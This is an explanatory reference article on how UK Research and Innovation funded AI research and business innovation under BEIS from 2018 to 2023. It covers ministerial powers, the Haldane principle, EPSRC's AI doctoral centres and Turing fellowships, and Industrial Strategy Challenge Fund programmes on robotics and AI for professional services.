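# How UK Research and Innovation funded AI research under BEIS, 2018 to 2023

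## What was UKRI, and how much of its spending did BEIS control?

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the United Kingdom's main public funder of research. It gives grants to universities and businesses across every discipline, and has funded artificial intelligence (AI) since it began work in April 2018. Until February 2023 it answered to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), a ministry created in July 2016. During that period, UKRI's AI funding reached researchers and firms by four main routes. Two were councils within UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which leads on AI research in universities, and Innovate UK, which supports innovation led by businesses. The other two were large funds that cut across the councils, the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund and the Strategic Priorities Fund. Ministers' control over the spending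 varied considerably by route.

### Why the government created UKRI

Until 2018 Britain had seven research councils, each with its own Royal Charter and field, and a looser body, Research Councils UK, to coordinate them. The government asked Sir Paul Nurse, a Nobel laureate in medicine, to review how well the councils supported research. According to a UK government press release (2015), the aim was to keep supporting world-leading science and to invest public money well. Nurse reported in November 2015. According to Bournemouth University's *Nurse review of the research councils key messages* (2015), he argued strongly against merging the councils and proposed that Research Councils UK should evolve into a stronger body, Research UK.

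According to the University of Cambridge's summary of the review, the councils would keep control of their own budgets and calls for proposals. Research UK would manage an additional common fund for work that crossed disciplines, social needs that no single council covered, emergencies, and adjusting the councils' portfolios as science changed. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, an advocacy group, listed a chief executive with "budgetary control" over science spending among the main recommendations. The two summaries are slightly at odds over who would control the councils' budgets. The arrangement that followed gave spending authority to the chief executive, who delegates it to each council.

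Nurse expressed his worry about old spending patterns most clearly in later evidence to the inquiry behind the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Balance and effectiveness of research and innovation spending* (2019). He said the medical and environmental councils had kept roughly the same share of the money for nearly fifty years, which "tells us that history is determining what is happening". Young fields such as AI have an interest in changing that pattern.

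UK Parliament's *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* (2017) went further than Nurse had proposed. It ended the seven councils as separate legal bodies, revoked their charters and re-created them as committees of UKRI. It also brought Innovate UK into UKRI, along with a new council, Research England, which took over the research side of the Higher Education Funding Council for England. Nurse had wanted Innovate UK and the Funding Council only to be represented in the governance of Research UK. The councils thus merged in law, but they kept their names, fields and separate budgets.

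The government expected that a single body could fund work that fell between the councils and speak for the whole system. Ministers also hoped that it would bring researchers closer to business and that pooled data would improve funding decisions.

### Nine councils and two kinds of university money

Seven of UKRI's nine councils are research councils, which fund research by subject. They cover arts and humanities, biology, social science, engineering and physical sciences (EPSRC), medicine, the environment, and the large facilities that physicists and astronomers use. The other two are Innovate UK and Research England. Under the Act, a minister can add, rename or abolish research councils, including EPSRC, by regulations after a consultation, but cannot remove Innovate UK or Research England that way.

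An executive chair runs each council with 5 to 12 independent members. A board above the councils consists of a chair, a chief executive, a chief finance officer and 9 to 12 independent members. The chief executive, at first Sir Mark Walport, is also UKRI's accounting officer and so is personally responsible for the public money UKRI spends.

That money came to about £6 billion a year at launch. By 2019-20 it was £7.8 billion, or 55% of the department's £14.1 billion, although BEIS did not run UKRI from day to day. In evidence that the Commons committee quoted, the Campaign for Science and Engineering said that 30% of public research spending was outside both UKRI and BEIS, with the health service and the Ministry of Defence among the large spenders.

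Universities get UKRI money in two ways, an arrangement called dual support. The research councils award competitive grants for particular projects. Research England gives English universities an annual block grant, most of it allocated according to a national assessment of research quality held about every seven years. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own bodies for this. A university can spend the quality-related part of its block grant on any research, including in subjects other than those that earned it. A vice-chancellor could use it to hire machine-learning researchers without UKRI having decided to fund AI, and a count of AI grants would not include that money.

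The main quality-related stream rose from £1,050 million in 2018-19 to £1,095 million the year after. The Russell Group, which represents large research universities, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that quality-related funding had fallen 13% in real terms between 2010-11 and 2017-18. The Act requires ministers to have regard to the need for a "reasonable balance" between project grants and block grants when they make a grant to UKRI, but nobody who gave evidence to the committee could say what the right balance was.

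### What BEIS could decide

BEIS and UKRI signed a framework document in May 2018 that set out the terms of their relationship (BEIS and UKRI, 2018). It conferred no legal powers, and the Act takes precedence over it, but it is the fullest account of who could do what. They planned to review it lightly every year, but the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found in 2025 that they had never updated it.

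BEIS's largest power was over budgets. The Secretary of State, the cabinet minister who headed the department, set a multi-year budget for UKRI and a separate one for each of the nine councils. UKRI's board advised on priorities and on the balance between disciplines, and the minister had to consider this advice but did not have to follow it. BEIS then sent UKRI a letter each year stating the sum and any conditions. Under the Act, the minister must publish the total and any part of it that the conditions allocate to a particular council. BEIS could also change the figures later in exceptional circumstances, such as an economic shock.

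Ministers approved UKRI's plans as well as its funding. Under the Act, the Secretary of State could ask the board for a research and innovation strategy and approve it "with or without modifications". UKRI also needed approval for its corporate plan and each annual update.

The Secretary of State also appointed UKRI's chair, chief executive, chief finance officer, other board members and all nine executive chairs, and could appoint one member to each council. The Secretary of State consulted the chair on most board posts and the chief executive on executive chairs, and the usual code on public appointments applied. UKRI's board chose the remaining council members. A BEIS official could attend board meetings and read the papers.

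If other means failed, the minister could issue a direction about how UKRI allocated or spent its grant, and UKRI would have to obey. BEIS undertook to use this power proportionately and gave serious financial management problems as an example of when it might do so. UKRI had to disclose that it had received a direction by its next annual report at the latest. Guidance was less binding, and UKRI was expected either to follow it or to explain why it could not.

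Finally, UKRI needed written approval from BEIS before spending anything above its delegated limits or on anything "novel or contentious". Under the UKRI framework document, research and innovation funding in general was neither. Spending was novel if the activity was new to UKRI, such as an unusual scheme or legal structure. It was contentious if it raised doubts about regularity, propriety, value for money or feasibility, or might cause a public or political row. An AI grant awarded through an ordinary competition would therefore not have needed a minister's approval simply because the science was new.

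The document named one kind of research as an exception, "dual use research of concern", meaning life sciences research that someone could misapply to threaten public health and safety. AI research with dangerous uses fell outside this definition, although BEIS gave the category only as an example of an exception.

UKRI agreed to offer ministers a part in every significant funding announcement, which may explain why a press release about an AI programme leads with a minister's name. Both sides accepted that researchers could publish their conclusions without political restriction.

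### What the Haldane principle covers

The Haldane principle was a check on these powers. It is named after Richard Haldane, who chaired a committee on the machinery of government in 1918, and for most of its history it was a convention that people interpreted as they liked. David Willetts, then science minister, tried to define it in a statement to Parliament in December 2010, which BEIS and UKRI reprinted at the back of the framework document.

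Willetts said that ministers should not choose which projects or researchers get money, or set priorities within a research council's allocation. Ministers did decide the total sum and how to divide it between the councils. While the councils still chose the projects and researchers, ministers could also ask them to consider how to help with national priorities, such as energy supply or an ageing population, provided this did not crowd out the councils' other work.

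The legal version is narrower. Under section 103 of the 2017 Act, the principle is that decisions on individual research proposals are best made "following an evaluation of the quality and likely impact of the proposals", for example by peer review. The definition does not cover overall budgets, strategic priorities or a council's internal priorities, although Willetts had expressly protected the last of these. If a minister had told EPSRC to spend more on AI and less on chemistry, that would have gone against the 2010 statement but probably not the statutory definition, because it would not have decided any individual proposal. BEIS also promised in the framework document to have regard to the 2010 statement, so the wider protection survived as policy, which a later government can change more easily than an Act.

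Even for individual proposals, the duty is fairly mild. The Secretary of State must "have regard to" the Haldane principle when making a grant to UKRI, setting its conditions or giving a direction. A minister must therefore take the principle into account, but the duty does not flatly forbid anything. Parliament used firmer language for Research England, where ministers may not frame conditions or directions by reference to particular programmes of research. The block grant therefore has stronger legal protection than individual proposals, although most people think of Haldane as the main protection for British science.

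Section 103 of the Act applies the Haldane principle to the seven research councils, but the framework document explicitly excludes Innovate UK and government funding of innovation. Innovate UK's purpose under the Act is to increase economic growth, and ministers have a more direct interest in that than in the merits of a physics proposal. The Haldane principle would not have stopped ministers from picking the winning companies, though this does not show that they did.

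UKRI's web page *Our relationship with the government* states the principle more broadly. It says that UKRI makes its funding decisions independently of government, "as per the Haldane principle", with no exception for Innovate UK. For Innovate UK's part of the budget, that statement can only describe practice.

### Following one pound to a university

Take a pound that ends up in an EPSRC grant to a university group working on machine learning.

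UKRI's funding began with the Treasury, the finance ministry, which settled BEIS's budget at a spending review. It did so on political and economic grounds, since research had to compete with other uses of public money. UKRI's chief executive and board advised the Secretary of State on the case for investment. Parliament then approved the money as part of BEIS's annual estimate.

The Secretary of State next divides up the science budget, the department's money for research and innovation, deciding how much goes to areas such as engineering and physical sciences, medicine, and Innovate UK. The Secretary of State bases this decision on the government's priorities and the advice of UKRI's board, and must by law consider the Haldane principle and the balance between project and block grants.

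UKRI's board approves EPSRC's delivery plan if it fits UKRI's strategy and the plans of the other councils. The chief executive gives authority over the budget to EPSRC's executive chair.

EPSRC then divides its funding among the disciplines in its field, so AI competes with chemistry, mathematics, materials and others. Under the framework document, the members of the council set the priorities for that split. They draw on their own expertise and on what EPSRC hears from researchers. This may well be the most important decision for AI, and normally neither ministers nor peer reviewers make it.

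No one looks at the group's proposal until the last step, when experts judge its quality and likely impact and EPSRC makes a decision based on their judgement. This is the only step that the statutory Haldane principle describes.

BEIS could ring-fence funds by giving UKRI a separate grant for a specific purpose, and UKRI then had to show that it had used the money for that purpose. Ministers also decided overall strategic priorities, with advice from UKRI. The framework document gives the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund as its example of a major programme decided this way. For such programmes, a minister chose the broad subject before any council weighed one discipline against another. BEIS had the most control over schemes such as the Aerospace Technology Institute, where it made the funding decisions and UKRI did the administration.

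BEIS controlled all of UKRI's spending in the sense that it set the total and divided it among the nine councils. Its control over what the research was about depended on how much of the money was earmarked for specific purposes, and that share was growing.

### The Commons inquiry and the government's reply

The Commons Science and Technology Committee looked into this between July 2018 and September 2019, receiving about 100 written submissions and hearing 29 witnesses. The Russell Group told it that the government was ring-fencing too much of the money available to universities, through overseas aid programmes and the National Productivity Investment Fund, the Treasury fund behind UKRI's new cross-cutting schemes. The group said the share of funding tied to such schemes had risen from 10% in 2017-18 to 19% in 2019-20, and that without them the core budgets of five of the nine councils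 would fall. It was worried about "responsive mode" grants, where researchers propose their own topics, and about postgraduate training.

The committee acknowledged the worry but did not "currently see this as a pressing concern". It asked UKRI to monitor the balance and publish the share ring-fenced for overseas aid. That seems rather relaxed, given that the share had nearly doubled in two years on the Russell Group's figures. But the Russell Group was an interested party, and rising total funding made it easier to expand one kind of spending without cutting another.

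The committee was more troubled by secrecy. UKRI had published how much money went into the large cross-cutting funds, but the committee found "no detail regarding how these decisions were made". Its members accepted that decisions about balance are "essentially political" and wanted the government to make them openly. They also thought individual research councils might have too much influence over the Strategic Priorities Fund. None of the committee's 24 recommendations was about ministers choosing projects.

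The government replied in March 2020, and Parliament published the reply that June in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Balance and effectiveness of research and innovation spending* (2020). The government said ring-fences were useful for making sure that money went to its priorities and for measuring what the money achieved. It said it would keep monitoring the balance between discovery research and research aimed at set challenges. It rejected the idea that councils had too much influence over the Strategic Priorities Fund.

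The government was less forthcoming on openness. When asked to set out its political choices transparently, it restated the minister's duties under section 103 and explained that officials would pass on UKRI's advice, but it did not offer to publish its reasons. In its own reply, UKRI supported publishing its advice on dual support and was still working out how to do so.

UKRI's reply also contains a small example of a minister exerting influence without using formal powers. In October 2019 the science minister, Chris Skidmore, told the head of Research England by letter that he would support further rounds of a fund for small but excellent research units, particularly to help them work on local problems. The letter was not a direction and did not choose any projects. But the recipient was appointed by the Secretary of State and depended on BEIS for the next year's budget, and so presumably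 took the minister's views seriously.

### UKRI after BEIS

The government broke up BEIS in February 2023 and moved UKRI to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade became UKRI's sponsor. Neither move required changing UKRI's legal framework, because the Act gives powers over UKRI to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department. In February 2024, a year after BEIS closed, sections 101 to 103 still contained the same powers over grants and directions, and the same definition of the Haldane principle, as in 2018.

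## How did EPSRC fund AI research and training in universities?

EPSRC had a little over £1 billion a year for most of the BEIS period, and AI had no fixed share of it. A university group could get EPSRC money for AI by proposing its own project, answering a call on a set subject, winning a fellowship or hosting a centre for doctoral training, which trains PhD students in one field and admits a new group each year. EPSRC also funded the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, which added AI to its remit in 2018.

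### EPSRC's budget

BEIS and UKRI published EPSRC's budget on several different bases, so the figures below are not a consistent series. The first three come from the UK government's *The Allocation of Funding for Research and Innovation* (2018), the fourth from UKRI's *2021/22 budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2021) and the last from a later UK government report. For 2020-21, UKRI's document gives a total for the whole organisation but doesn't break it down by council.

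| Year | EPSRC budget | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017-18 | £1,052m | Core funding, infrastructure, overseas aid and some earmarked programmes |
| 2018-19 | £1,148m | As above |
| 2019-20 | £1,110m (planned) | As above |
| 2021-22 | £1,224m | £946m core, £145m infrastructure, £128m earmarked programmes, £5m corporate costs |
| 2022-23 | £621m | Core funding on a narrower definition |

The drop in the last row reflects an accounting change. UKRI (2022) took "collective talent funding", infrastructure and cross-council programmes out of the councils' figures and showed them separately. Calculated the same way, EPSRC's budget for 2021-22 was £617 million, so it rose slightly the next year.

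EPSRC's core budget was under some pressure when UKRI began. BEIS's predecessor, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (BIS), had planned for EPSRC's day-to-day funding to fall from £807 million in 2016-17 to £783 million in 2019-20, according to BIS's *The Allocation of Science and Research Funding 2016/17 to 2019/20*. The £946 million for 2021-22 was much higher, but it included £90 million for pandemic grant extensions, which EPSRC handled as part of a UKRI-wide scheme, and some extra money for mathematics. With a flat core budget, EPSRC could expand AI only by cutting funding for another subject or by getting earmarked money from the government.

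### How researchers got the money

Researchers could apply at any time with their own idea, even if EPSRC or the government had not already made the topic a priority. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme* lists standard grants, larger programme grants and fellowships as open to AI proposals, provided that most of the research is in engineering and the physical sciences. By the time of the government's 2018 AI Sector Deal, EPSRC had 159 grants under the heading "artificial intelligence technologies", worth £83 million in total, an average of about £520,000 each.

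In a targeted call, EPSRC names the subject and researchers compete for funding within it. One call, for AI that would help Britain reach net zero emissions, funded seven projects, on subjects such as carbon capture, biogas and breeding miscanthus, an energy crop. Another funded 22 projects in health. Researchers could also propose subjects themselves. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which the Strategic Priorities Fund later paid for, began as a submission from academics to EPSRC's "Big Ideas" process.

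Fellowships support a named person for several years. To set up a doctoral centre, universities first submit an outline, and EPSRC invites those with the best outlines to make a full bid. The centre recruits the students, so neither EPSRC nor its reviewers choose individual PhD topics.

The Turing Institute received core funding, which supports the organisation as a whole. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) had founded it with EPSRC in 2015. EPSRC contributed £42 million in 2017, and Lloyd's Register, Intel and ARM contributed £30 million. AI became part of the institute's official remit only the following year, when eight more universities were joining. Lists of AI funding often include the £42 million, although EPSRC had committed it to a data science institute. EPSRC has since invested a further £100 million.

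### From a review to a programme

The government asked Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, later Facebook's vice president of AI, how to grow the British AI industry. Their report, *Growing the AI Industry in the UK*, appeared in October 2017. Three of the proposals in the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) directly concerned EPSRC. Hall and Pesenti recommended creating at least 200 more AI PhD places, with the number growing each year; setting up an international fellowship scheme named after Turing; and making the Turing Institute the national institute for AI.

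In its *AI Sector Deal* of April 2018, the UK government accepted all three proposals. It promised 200 extra doctoral studentships a year by 2020-21, at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places at any one time by 2025, and a first group of ten Turing fellows. It also backed the Alan Turing Institute's expansion but announced no new funding for it.

The deal was nominally worth up to £950 million. Up to £603 million of this was newly allocated, including contributions from industry and universities, and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. The UK government listed three amounts under EPSRC: £300 million for research related to "data science and AI", the £83 million for 159 grants, and the £42 million for the Turing Institute. It did not say which of these came from existing budgets. The £300 million and £42 million add up to exactly £342 million, which suggests that all the "existing"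 money was EPSRC's and that the £83 million was part of the £300 million. If so, the deal added nothing to EPSRC's ordinary AI research, and the new money for EPSRC was for people.

### The doctoral centres

EPSRC was already running a competition for doctoral centres when the deal was published, and the government put £100 million into it for AI. UKRI picked 16 centres at 14 universities. According to UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*, outside partners, including the health service, AstraZeneca, Rolls-Royce and Google, added £78 million, and the universities added £23 million.

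These sums imply that UKRI paid half, but a government press release that FE News reprinted put its share at two thirds. The most likely explanation is that some of the partners' £78 million was in kind, such as staff time or data, and that the press release counted only cash.

The centres were to train about 1,000 students over eight years, with about 200 starting each year for five years from September 2019. That delivered the 200 places a year, but the target of 1,000 places at any one time was harder to reach. Five intakes over eight years imply a PhD of about four years, so the first group would leave as the last arrived, and the centres would hold at most about 800 students. AI students with other public funding may have made up the difference.

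Most of the centres focused on applications of AI. Four dealt with medicine, two with the environment, and others with music, speech and electronics. University College London had one on the foundations of AI. The focus on applications fits what ministers wanted from the Industrial Strategy, though it may also reflect how much easier it is to find a paying partner for medical AI than for theory.

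The government announced the £100 million in 2018 and publicised it again in 2019, when it named the winning universities. Times Higher Education's *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan* (2019) pointed out that the funding was not new, so a total based on press releases would count it at least twice.

UKRI ran a second round in 2023, after BEIS had closed. It awarded £117 million to 12 centres to train around 900 students over eight years. The first students started in 2024-25. That is about £130,000 of public money per student, compared with £100,000 in the first round. Hall and Pesenti had wanted the number of students to keep growing, but the second round funded slightly fewer than the first.

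### The Turing AI Fellowships

The money for the fellowships, £46 million, came in the 2018 Budget, according to UKRI's *New Turing AI fellows to deliver world-class AI research*. It paid for three groups:

- The Turing Institute appointed the first five fellows in 2019.
- EPSRC ran the second competition, for mid-career researchers. Fifteen won five-year Acceleration Fellowships in 2020, with £20 million of public money and over £10 million in cash and kind from partners.
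- Five World-Leading Researcher Fellowships followed in 2021. These were much larger, since each fellow was to build a research centre. The government put in £18 million and industry £15.7 million, according to Research Professional News' *Fellowships aim to have “transformative effect on international AI research and innovation*.

The £46 million paid for 25 fellows, well above the ten in the Sector Deal. UKRI's website gives the figure as 30, and the UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* lists 30 names, but the last five, who won their awards in 2023 and 2024, were funded from a further £20 million that Rishi Sunak announced as Chancellor.

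The fellowships were meant to stop universities losing their best AI researchers to companies and other countries, and they continued after BEIS closed. In December 2025 EPSRC opened a version for researchers living abroad, with each fellowship worth up to £4.5 million, according to the University of Glasgow's *Turing AI Global Fellowships* (2025).

### How EPSRC chose which areas of AI to grow

EPSRC publishes a strategy for each of its research areas. The substance of its AI strategy, UKRI's *Artificial intelligence technologies*, dates from soon after the Sector Deal, although the document was still on UKRI's website in 2026. In it, EPSRC said it aimed to make the most of the government's Industrial Strategy, which had made AI and data one of four "grand challenges", and of the National Productivity Investment Fund.

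EPSRC particularly wanted researchers to explain how AI systems made decisions, a goal it called "key". It also wanted them to check that systems were dependable wherever safety or security was at stake, and to work with social scientists, roboticists and specialists in how people use computers. It was concerned that British research on computer hardware was not keeping up with the growth of data-intensive machine learning.

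EPSRC wrote that universities "should not try to imitate industry" and should look for opportunities that companies had missed or could not yet make profitable, especially those that would benefit society. It gave this advice because universities were struggling to keep people after their PhDs, although EPSRC thought PhD recruitment was healthy. Universities could not match companies on salaries, computing power or data. Access to computing power was becoming decisive in AI, but EPSRC advised universities only to try alternatives such as commercial cloud services.

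The strategy describes directions but sets no budget or target for any of them. EPSRC could use it to steer research through targeted calls and the choice of doctoral centres, but had less influence over standard grants, where researchers proposed the ideas.

### The UKRI AI Review

In 2019 and 2020 EPSRC led a review of AI across all nine councils. An external advisory group took part, and the reviewers consulted people from more than 300 organisations. UKRI published the result in 2021 as *Transforming our world with AI*.

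Britain ranked third in the world for AI research and innovation but eleventh for getting results from it, according to the summary on UKRI's *AI review* page. UKRI's answer was to support discovery research, responsible AI, applications, business adoption, skills, data, computing, work across disciplines, international projects and public engagement. It also wanted a central organisation, building on the Turing Institute, to bring the community together.

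The government took up these aims that September in its *National AI Strategy* (2021). It announced a National AI Research and Innovation Programme, which UKRI would run across all its councils, to replace a "siloed and discipline-focused" landscape with a connected one. The government gave the programme no budget of its own and described it as a way to "align funding programmes across UKRI". Several awards have since matched the review's recommendations.

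| Aim in the 2021 report | Money that matches it |
|---|---|
| Discovery research on new AI methods | £80m for nine EPSRC research hubs, three of them on mathematics and computing theory (2024) |
| Responsible and trustworthy AI | £30.7m for Responsible AI UK, a consortium under the University of Southampton |
| Applications in areas such as health and the environment | £13m for the health call and £13m for the net zero call |
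| Skilled people | The second round of doctoral centres and the extra £20m for fellows |
| A central organisation building on the Turing Institute | EPSRC's further £100m for the institute |
| Access to data and computing power | A government promise in 2021 to study computing needs |

It is hard to know how much of this UKRI's review caused. Its aims were so broad that almost any AI grant would match one of them, and the doctoral centres and fellowships continued schemes that began before it. The two largest new awards to universities in the table, for the hubs and the second doctoral centres, came after BEIS closed. During the BEIS years, the Hall and Pesenti review affected EPSRC's AI spending far more than UKRI's review did.

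### Money for safe and trustworthy AI

EPSRC had no separate budget line for AI safety in the 2018 or 2021 allocations, but it did support work under that name or a similar one, mostly with the government's new money for people. Two of the first 16 doctoral centres were in this area: Safe and Trusted AI at King's College London, and Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI at Bath. The Bath centre also set out to train social scientists and policy experts, according to the University of Bath's *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable, responsible and transparent AI*. If UKRI divided its £100 million evenly among the 16 centres, these two received about £12.5 million between them.

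Five of the 25 original Turing fellows had projects on safe, robust or trustworthy AI, judging by the project titles. For example, Yarin Gal at Oxford worked on public challenges to make AI systems safer and more robust, and Adrian Weller at Cambridge worked on trustworthy machine learning. EPSRC must also have paid for related work through its standard grants, since it encouraged research on explanation and dependability in its strategy, but EPSRC did not count those grants separately.

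In these programmes, "safe" mostly meant reliable, fair and explainable. In the National AI Strategy, the UK government said it took seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence that does not share human aims. It covered UKRI's part in dealing with that risk in half a sentence, saying that the new research programme's emphasis on AI theory "will support safety". In February 2024, a year after BEIS closed, EPSRC took on a £9 million scheme for British and American researchers to work on safer and more trustworthy AI, as well as AI for science. The money came from the International Science Partnerships Fund, outside EPSRC's core budget.

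### How much did UKRI spend on AI in all?

The best total for the BEIS years comes from the 2021 report, in which UKRI valued its "current investment portfolio" in AI at more than £1 billion. About £410 million of this was in large strategic investments "using or supporting" the development of AI. The other £665 million or so covered research and innovation, and people and skills. UKRI's chief executive, Ottoline Leyser, still cited a "£1bn portfolio" in February 2024, in UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*.

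The £1 billion is almost certainly not a yearly sum. A portfolio normally means the full value of all the awards running at one time, and some of these lasted for years. Doctoral centres ran for eight years and Acceleration Fellowships for five. If the average was five years, £1 billion would mean roughly £200 million a year, but the average is a guess. Spending £1 billion a year would have taken about an eighth of UKRI's whole budget in 2021-22. The figure can also include investments that merely use AI. Both totals are rounded snapshots, so the match between them does not mean that spending stayed the same between 2021 and 2024.

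The National AI Strategy gave a larger figure of more than £2.3 billion for government investment in AI since 2014. This total covered the whole of government, so it cannot be used as a figure for UKRI. It included £250 million for an AI laboratory in the health service and over £372 million that the state-owned British Business Bank had invested in companies. It excluded defence and, according to a footnote, was not exhaustive.

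There is no consistent yearly series for UKRI's AI spending under BEIS, and building one now would be difficult, mainly because it is hard to decide what counts as AI. EPSRC files fundamental work under "artificial intelligence technologies" and applications under the subject they serve, so a project that uses machine learning to find new materials may not be recorded as AI. In the Sector Deal, EPSRC's AI funding was £83 million or £300 million, depending on whether applications were included. UKRI tended to announce awards at their full value, so it is hard to tell from the announcements what it paid out in a given year. Some of the AI money in universities also came from funds that EPSRC did not control.

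## How did the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund and Innovate UK pay for AI in business?

Companies usually got UKRI money for AI by winning a competition that Innovate UK ran. Innovate UK paid for some competitions from its own budget and others from the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which the government announced in November 2016 to raise productivity through research on industrial and social problems. The Fund had £3.0 billion for the eight years from 2017-18, all from the National Productivity Investment Fund. Between 2018 and 2022, about a quarter of UKRI's grant funding went to Innovate UK, 11% to the Fund and almost half to the research councils, according to Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *UK Value Capture from Innovation* (2025).

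### How a competition worked

For each competition, Innovate UK announced a subject and a sum of money, and companies applied with a project, often jointly with universities or other firms. One competition offered £15 million for robots to inspect, maintain and repair equipment in extreme environments, according to Innovate UK's *Results of Competition* (2018).

The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation's management of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund* (2021) gives the fullest account of how applications were assessed and projects monitored. Up to five experts assessed each application against ten questions. UKRI also considered the views of the challenge director, whom it had recruited to run that part of the Fund. Winners then had to pass financial checks, accept the funding conditions and sign agreements with their partners. Once a project was running, an independent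 monitoring officer scored it every quarter on matters such as cost, time and risk.

The grant covered only part of the cost, and the companies had to find the rest, an arrangement called co-investment. For example, a group of nine organisations wanted to inspect and repair offshore wind farms with an autonomous boat, a drone and a crawling robot. Their project cost £4.2 million, of which the Fund paid £3.0 million. The maker of a virtual-reality trainer that used AI to analyse people's soft skills got £199,000 towards a cost of £284,000.

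### Who chose the subjects

The Fund paid for 24 programmes, called "challenges", on subjects such as batteries or food production. Each had its own budget and competitions. The government chose the challenges in three yearly waves, using a different method each time.

In 2017-18 ministers wanted the Fund running quickly, and BEIS picked the challenges without consulting industry or universities. It also put £283 million into 596 projects that the research councils and Innovate UK had found among the entries to recent competitions. The National Audit Office says that BEIS selected these projects itself. This came close to a department choosing individual winners, although experts had presumably assessed the projects already, and UKRI did not yet exist.

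For the second wave, in 2018-19, the research councils, Innovate UK and government departments suggested the challenges. Only in the third wave did the government issue an open call for ideas:

1. UKRI invited companies and academics to suggest challenges, and received 252 responses.
2. UKRI drew up a shortlist with BEIS and discussed it with industry and academia. The Secretary of State then decided which challenges to approve.
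3. UKRI wrote a business case for the whole wave, and separate cases for individual challenges. BEIS and then the Treasury had to approve the case for the wave.
4. UKRI ran competitions for projects within each challenge.

The two challenges most concerned with AI came before the open call. BEIS chose robotics in the first wave, and public bodies proposed AI for professional services in the second. Businesses could compete for the money, but only for the kinds of AI the government had already chosen.

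### How much of the Fund was for AI?

The National Audit Office listed £302 million of the Fund under AI and data, one of the Industrial Strategy's four grand challenges, but most of this was for other technologies. About £173 million was for quantum technology, £70 million for digital security and £39 million for virtual and augmented reality. The remaining £20 million was for "next generation services", the programme on AI in law, insurance and accountancy.

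The government had put most of the AI under other headings. Robotics was under mobility, and the use of health data for early diagnosis was under ageing society. Neither total below is official, because the National Audit Office did not count AI separately and the classification is this reference's own.

| Challenge | Grand challenge | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next generation services | AI and data | £20.4m | £20.4m |
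| Robotics for a safer world | Future of mobility | £112.0m | £112.0m |
| Data to early diagnosis and precision medicine | Ageing society | – | £223.2m |
| Self-driving vehicles | Future of mobility | – | £26.0m |
| **Total** | | **£132.4m** | **£381.6m** |

AI's share of the Fund was 4% on the narrow count and 13% on the wide one. The wide count overstates AI spending by including the early diagnosis challenge's support for genome sequencing at UK Biobank, a large store of health data. But it also leaves out AI projects in challenges that were mainly about something else, such as a raspberry-picking robot that received £507,000 from the food production challenge. Neither count includes the 596 early projects. The true figure is probably between the two, but a precise one would require checking the projects one by one.

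### Robots for hazardous places

Robotics for a safer world was meant to take people out of dangerous work in the North Sea, nuclear plants, space and deep mines, according to UKRI's *Area of investment and support*. EPSRC and Innovate UK ran it together. The final evaluation, Technopolis and Ipsos MORI's *ISCF Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in Extreme Environments* (2023), put public spending at £112.4 million. Partners added £49.7 million in cash and £30.2 million in kind, and other public bodies added £7.6 million.

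The programme counts as support for business, but its largest share, £49.3 million (44%), went to four university-led research hubs. Another £31.2 million paid for 42 joint research projects, and £22.3 million for 36 "demonstrators", in which mostly small companies tested their robots at real sites. The rest went on 67 smaller grants during the pandemic, some in new fields such as farming and construction.

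The hubs were supposed to bring academics and industry together, but Technopolis and Ipsos MORI found that companies took only a limited part in most of them. Industry was more involved in the nuclear work. Sellafield, a nuclear site in Cumbria, tested an autonomous vehicle with one hub and commissioned work on AI-assisted robots to cut and sort contaminated waste.

The biggest commercial success was Wootzano, which makes dexterous robots for packing fruit and vegetables rather than for work in hazardous places. It won a deal worth £300 million, which the evaluators thought could be a result of the programme. They found little evidence of other sales. Nuclear sites and space agencies are cautious customers, and there are few of them.

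To estimate what difference the grants made, the evaluators compared the winners with applicants whom UKRI had turned down.

| | Successful applicants | Unsuccessful applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly research spending on robotics and AI for extreme environments | Fell from £2.66m to £1.48m | Fell from £2.02m to £0.68m |
| Change in average yearly turnover | Down £0.9m | Down £0.8m |
| Average technical progress of projects | Up one level on a nine-point scale | None |
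| Companies that raised equity from 2018 to 2023 | 131, with just over £1bn in total | 95, with £85m in total |

In the first row, research spending fell by 44% for the winners and 67% for the others, which suggests that the programme limited the fall. The second row suggests that it had no effect on turnover. But only 85 applicants answered the final survey, and the evaluators' results on research spending varied slightly between samples. The equity figures do not depend on the survey, but a few very large deals could account for much of the £1 billion.

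The survey also shows why it is risky to rely on winners' accounts of what would have happened without a grant. Of the successful applicants, 53% said their project would not have gone ahead at all. But 59% of the unsuccessful applicants with projects for extreme environments had gone ahead anyway, though usually more slowly or with fewer objectives.

### AI for lawyers, insurers and accountants

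Next generation services was much smaller. Innovate UK ran it with the Economic and Social Research Council, UKRI's social science council, according to UKRI's *The next generation of artificial intelligence (AI) services*. *ISCF Next Generation Services Evaluation* (Glass, Rosemberg and colleagues, 2022) reported that the two bodies granted £20.3 million to 48 projects between late 2018 and early 2022, and that participants added £9.4 million.

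About two thirds of the grant money went to joint projects between technology companies and the firms that might use their products. One competition set aside £5.84 million for small consortia, according to Innovate UK's *Transforming Accountancy, Insurance and Legal Services with AI and Data* (2018). The winners included a legal provider that planned a tool to make the insurance market more transparent.

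The challenge also paid for three academic research projects. In one, academics, lawyers and programmers studied where AI could legitimately resolve disputes and drew up training and codes of practice, according to Innovate UK Business Connect (2020). The researchers found that by 2021 about half of solicitors in England and Wales routinely used at least one type of AI-assisted legal software. A second project, at Sheffield, looked at what stopped medium-sized law and accountancy firms from building a business around AI.

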